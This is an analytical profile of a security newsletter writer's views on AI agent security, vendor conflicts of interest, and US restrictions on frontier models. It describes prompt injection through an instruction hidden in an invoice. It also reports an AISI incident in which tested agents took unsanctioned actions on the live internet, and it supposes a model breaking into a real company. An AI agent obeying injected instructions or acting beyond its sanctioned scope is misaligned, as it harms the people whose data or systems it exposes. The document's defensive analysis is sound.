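AI has gradually become the publication's main subject. The headline of issue 22, from November 2024, listed board presentations, open-source policy and a US defence memo on AI, among other things. Four of the six items in the headline of issue 95, from May 2026, were about AI, including AI-assisted hacking and ways to trick models with hidden instructions. Hughes's view of the technology also changed. In the first issue, he endorsed a rebuttal of research in which AI agents had exploited known flaws, and said it might be a while before reality matched the hype. By June 2026, he was arguing that defenders needed their own AI agents to keep up with attackers.

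The audience figures have fallen. In mid-2025, Hughes told potential sponsors in issue 51 and others that they could reach "over 45,000 subscribers". The number fell to "over 40,000" in November and "over 31,000" in January 2026, a total drop of nearly a third in about seven months. Hughes has given no explanation. The website now advertises more than 30,000 weekly readers.

### Sponsors and disclosures

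Companies can pay to sponsor an issue. Near the top, Hughes invites sponsors to get in touch and describes his readers as developers, engineers, security leaders and business executives. A promotion usually follows. Issue 74 promoted Drata, which sells compliance software, with the line "take control of your compliance posture today". A 2025 issue promoted an online summit hosted by the security vendor Cycode, where Hughes was one of the speakers. In January 2026, the same spot advertised an online discussion with his new colleagues at Zenity.

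Hughes tells readers about many of his business interests. He announced the Zenity job in his newsletter and promised that it would not change his work on the newsletter. In issue 74, he said that he was Endor Labs' chief security adviser before praising a new product from the company. When the Defense Department restricted consulting contracts in 2025, he disclosed that he owned a company that served the department, then argued that the department still needed outside expertise. These disclosures let readers take his interests into account, but they do not make his praise for Endor Labs more independent.

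Hughes also regularly writes essays about vendors' own research, including Sonatype's annual supply chain report, Verizon's data breach studies, and two reports by Intruder, which sells tools for finding exposed systems. These companies often have data that nobody else can collect, such as Intruder's figures from 3,000 small and medium-sized businesses, but they also profit when readers worry about the problems they measure. The website's list does not mark any of these essays as sponsored, and there is no evidence that the companies paid for them.

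In the first issue, Hughes recommended an article about why security products are hard to judge. According to the article, buyers often cannot tell whether a product works, so they rely on founders' backgrounds, analysts' mentions and the opinions of peers. A favourable write-up in a newsletter with tens of thousands of subscribers can serve the same purpose, so vendors have reason to want Hughes's attention whether or not they pay for it.

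## The move into AI security: his roles and his arguments

Hughes has also worked for security vendors. By the end of 2025 he was chief security adviser to Endor Labs, which sells tools for checking the open-source code in a company's software, and he had advised other security startups. Startups often pay advisers in shares, though it is unclear whether any of these did. He came to AI security through his book with Huang and through OWASP.

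At the end of 2025, OWASP published its first Top 10 for agentic applications, a list of the main security risks of AI agents. The risks range from attackers hijacking an agent's goal to failures that cascade through connected systems. Hughes wrote in issue 82 of Resilient Cyber (2026) that he contributed as a member of the project's Distinguished Review Board.

In January 2026, around the time he left the leadership of Aquia, Hughes became vice president of security strategy at Zenity. Zenity sells software that finds the AI agents in a company, checks their settings and access, and monitors them as they run to stop harmful actions. The company has since raised $125 million with backing from SoftBank, Hitachi and LG, as Dina reported in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models* (2026).

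Hughes explained why he joined Zenity in issue 79 of Resilient Cyber (2026). He wrote that he had evaluated many security products, and that Zenity's team repeatedly stood out because it covered the whole life of an agent and published good research. He compared the moment to the arrival of cloud computing, when companies also needed new ways to see and govern what they were running. His job was to work with customers, partners and the wider security community, and help "define and mature" the market for agent security.

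It is unclear whether Hughes still works at Zenity. The company listed him as vice president in May 2026, but his Cloud Security Alliance profile in November listed him only as the founder of Resilient Cyber. The profile also leaves out Aquia, so its omission of Zenity is weak evidence that he has left. He was probably still at Zenity when he wrote his June essays on AI policy, and may have been in August.

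### What an agent adds to a model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program, often called a harness, that lets it act. Given a task, the model outputs a request for a tool, such as a file search. The harness runs the search and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. The harness also holds the agent's passwords, memory and any limits its owners have set.

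Suppose a company has an AI agent that answers suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices. The agent can search the finance department's shared drive and send email. When a supplier asks for all the records on its account, the agent finds the right invoices, but also a spreadsheet with the bank details of 300 suppliers, because this supplier's name is in it. It emails both to the supplier. Nobody attacked the company, and the agent had permission to open the spreadsheet and send the message. A model without tools could at worst have written a wrong answer.

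Hughes drew attention to this kind of harm in issue 82 by endorsing an article's argument that many damaging cases involve an agent doing something technically allowed. He also passed on Microsoft's warning that data leaving through an agent may blend in with normal activity. In the example, the company's logs would show an authorized account opening a file and sending a routine email.

An attacker could cause the same leak on purpose by hiding an instruction in an invoice. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model does not firmly separate the instructions it should follow from the data it should only read. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose analysis Hughes summarized, calls such a model a "confused deputy", meaning a system with real authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. Hughes added that OpenAI had admitted the problem may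 never go away for the current type of model.

The company can still limit the damage by confining the agent to the requesting supplier's folder and holding every attachment until an employee approves it. Neither measure requires the model to detect the trick. Hughes favours fixed rules like these over a second model that checks the first, because the same hidden text may fool both.

### The model and its harness

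In August 2026 Hughes summed up this approach in the title of an essay on OWASP's new list of risks for applications built on language models, "It Was Never the Model". In the subtitle, he told practitioners to focus on "the harness around the model". He had made a similar case in "Securing AI Where It Acts", on Zenity's blog.

The OWASP list gives Hughes useful evidence. The security firm Citadelo reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP now says developers cannot prevent prompt injection and should design their systems assuming that someone will fool the model. Agents have also moved into the top three risks. OWASP drew on 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, but those databases mostly record flaws that somebody can name and patch, so they probably undercount cases in which a model made a bad decision.

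Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulation but mistakenly connect it to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's system. This fits Hughes's argument well, since the model would have stayed inside the test without the connection. But suppose the model had also seen signs that the company was real and continued anyway. A more careful model would have stopped, even in the same faulty harness.

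The model's judgement matters even more once an agent is in use. A tester can cut the internet connection, but the invoice agent is useless unless it can read real files and write to real people. Its owners can narrow that access, but they depend on the model to use the rest well. The harness limits how much damage a bad decision can do, but how often the agent makes one depends partly on the model. "Never the model" is therefore too strong as an explanation of what goes wrong, though Hughes's advice is still sensible for a company that buys its models from someone else, because the harness is the part it can change.

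In "Learning From the Frontier", Hughes also drew lessons for companies that deploy agents from an episode at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. He published the piece two days after AISI disclosed the episode. AISI had given agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the passage Willison quoted in *Incident Report* (2026).

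The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more cautious, and wrote that the disclosure was "not evidence of ordinary production deployment". The firm is right that the numbers don't represent ordinary deployments, because few companies would turn off safety filters on purpose. But many do give agents internet access, so Hughes had reason to look for lessons. One lesson complicates his own thesis, because internet access alone did not determine what the agents did. They had it throughout, yet most attempts passed without an unsanctioned action. Differences between the two challenges may explain some of the variation.

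### Old failings in new software

In issue 79, which announced his new job, Hughes agreed with a blog post that exotic attacks, such as poisoning a model, had caused far less trouble than ransomware. He expected most real AI incidents to come from "age old problems" in companies that do not know which agents they have, what those agents can reach or who is responsible for them.

One example in the same issue was a flaw that researchers had found in n8n, a tool for building automated workflows and agents. The flaw had the maximum severity score and exposed an estimated 100,000 servers to takeover. It was an ordinary software flaw that an update could fix, but a company can only install the update if it knows that someone on its staff is running n8n. That is getting harder to know. Hughes cited OpenAI figures showing that coding-related messages from workers outside IT and engineering had grown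 36% in six months, and some of those workers will build agents without telling the security team.

Later that month he pointed to a study of 42,447 "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. This problem is also familiar, since developers have long installed outside code without checking it.

Prompt injection fits the prediction less well. The NCSC warns against treating it like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone uses a web form to pass commands to a database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but language models offer no equivalent. The flaw is new, although the best available defence, giving a system only the access it needs, is decades old. Hughes's prediction is therefore a better guide to what companies should do than to how agents fail.

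### Who loses when a government restricts a model

Hughes wants security teams to adopt AI early because attackers already have. In June 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's partners had used its Claude models to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Organizations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. He admitted that AI had not yet sped up repairs the way it had attacks. In July he conceded that rising costs cast doubt on answering every AI security problem with more AI.

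That June, Anthropic released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign access to both after a report that users could turn them into unrestricted hacking tools. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. The government lifted the restrictions about 18 days after imposing them.

In Resilient Cyber's *Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem*, Hughes compared the order to a company banning a popular tool. Employees keep using it through personal accounts, where the security team can no longer see what they do. He thinks attackers respond to restrictions in the same way. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse. This allowed Anthropic in 2025 to detect an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, ban the accounts and warn the victims. But anyone can download an open-weight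 model and run it unmonitored, and the Chinese company Z.ai had just released a strong one, GLM-5.2. Hughes concluded that the order took a good tool away from defenders, while attackers could switch to another model.

He borrowed much of this from Saxe, who argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a black market in access to such models would follow. Hughes extended the argument in "How America Talked Itself Into Chinese Open Source AI", a July 2026 essay for Resilient Cyber. He cited a test by the security startup AISLE in which eight small, cheap models all detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. But recognizing a flaw that has already been found is easier than searching a whole operating system for an unknown one.

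Supporters of restriction have a serious argument. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws well enough to make existing defences inadequate, though it called the restrictions on Mythos excessive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to require safety tests before any developer releases a frontier model, open or closed. He points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, a point Hughes called "real and worth taking seriously".

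The effect of a restriction depends largely on how far behind the open models are. In April 2026 a US government centre estimated that China's leading model trailed the best American ones by about eight months, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift*. That is more than five times the 43 days Hughes cites for repairs, so a delay could be useful if defenders had the stronger model in the meantime. The gap may have narrowed since. By July another Chinese model led a public ranking in six of seven categories, but those included content creation and data analytics, which are poor measures of hacking ability.

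Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, itself a defence of open models, points out that far fewer people can afford the hardware to run a leading model than can download one. A restriction might therefore still keep the strongest capabilities from some attackers, at least for a while.

Hughes's own evidence is mixed on whether attackers could switch to open models without losing capability. In June he wrote that they "already have equivalent capabilities" through open models. In July he wrote that GLM-5.2 matched the closed models on mainstream coding but trailed them on the hardest and longest tasks. People worried about Mythos because it could handle long tasks, including a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Hughes also gave no evidence that attackers changed models because of the order, though 18 days was a short time to see such a change.

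The 10,000 flaws are a problem for Hughes's argument too, because Anthropic's chosen partners found them. Their success shows that giving strong models to defenders is valuable, and a developer can do that while withholding the models from everyone else. Hughes has a good case against suddenly cutting off access for defenders and attackers alike, but a much weaker one against a staged release that starts with defenders.

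### Volunteers and deadlines

The government had tried a gentler approach earlier that month. An executive order of 2 June encouraged developers to give officials and "trusted partners" early access to new models, but expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hughes responded the next day in "The Vulnpocalypse Won't Wait for Interagency Coordination", published by Resilient Cyber (2026). ("Vulnpocalypse" is a name for the flood of flaws that AI is uncovering.)

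He thought the order had the right aims but doubted the government could move fast enough. It allowed up to 30 days of early access, less than the median time for fixing a flaw under active attack. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA a month to set up a joint clearinghouse for flaws, which Hughes, after years in and around federal agencies, considered wildly optimistic. A hiring programme meant to supply the staff had brought in ten people by late May. Participation was also voluntary for developers.

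The order gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives for civilian agencies, and Hughes worried about its budget and staffing. CISA issued its directive on fixing flaws eight days later, sooner than he expected, and he welcomed it. He had worried more about agencies carrying it out, which they still have to do. Within weeks, the government also went beyond voluntary measures and restricted Anthropic's models.

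Hughes is clearer about what he opposes than about what should replace it. He finds voluntary cooperation too slow and model bans self-defeating. He also thinks a US law against open weights would bind American developers while Chinese models stayed in circulation. He mainly proposes getting the strongest models to defenders quickly. He also wants companies to treat a downloaded model like any other outside component, by checking its origin, verifying that nobody has altered it and monitoring it in use. OWASP is developing an AI version of the SBOM for this purpose. These measures would help a careful company protect itself, but they would do little to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

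### His commercial interest

Zenity sells what Hughes recommends. In issue 79 he said companies lacked governance, inventory, visibility, secure settings and defences for agents while they run, having praised Zenity earlier in the issue for offering nearly all of these. He also warned that startups focused on exotic attacks against models might struggle, and such startups compete with Zenity for security budgets. Three weeks before Hughes published "It Was Never the Model", Dina reported on Zenity's funding under a headline that began "The danger isn't the AI model".

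His essays on restriction benefit Zenity less directly. The company gains when more businesses use agents, and businesses that run their own models have to do their own monitoring. Hughes told newsletter readers about the job in January but did not mention it in "Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem".

There is no sign that Hughes changed his views to suit his employer. He had co-written a book on securing agents and reviewed OWASP's list before he joined Zenity, and he may have chosen the company because he already agreed with it. In July he noted that Anthropic, which warns about open models, sells access to closed ones, so "the safety case and the commercial case happen to point the same direction". He asked readers to keep both facts in mind, without accusing Anthropic of bad faith. Readers can fairly consider his own arguments alongside his employer's commercial interests in the same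 way.

His advice to limit what agents can reach has the best independent support. The NCSC, which has no product to sell, describes prompt injection in a way that points to the same remedy. OWASP is less independent here, since Hughes reviewed one of its lists and publicly discussed with two Zenity colleagues how and why the project created it. Security chiefs share some of his concerns. Townsend (2026) reported in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* that they were rethinking basic security habits and trying to rein in agents with too many privileges. As potential customers, they would have to pay for any new tools, so they have little reason to exaggerate the need.

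The SANS Institute, a security training organization, also concluded that the restrictions in the June order probably hurt defenders more than attackers, and 76 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. But defenders had an interest in opposing it, because they had lost a tool they wanted. The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance are more detached. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took a warning they issued that June to mean that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands. If so, Hughes is right that the capability is spreading, though the warning does not settle whether delaying that spread is worth the drawbacks.

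His doubts about the voluntary order also have support outside the industry. In *Rapid Reaction*, a collection of comments from experts at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Nicholas Leiserson called the order "simultaneously necessary, insufficient, and misguided in its use of the interagency". Another contributor warned against giving agencies early access to models and hoping they would patch faster with a limited workforce.
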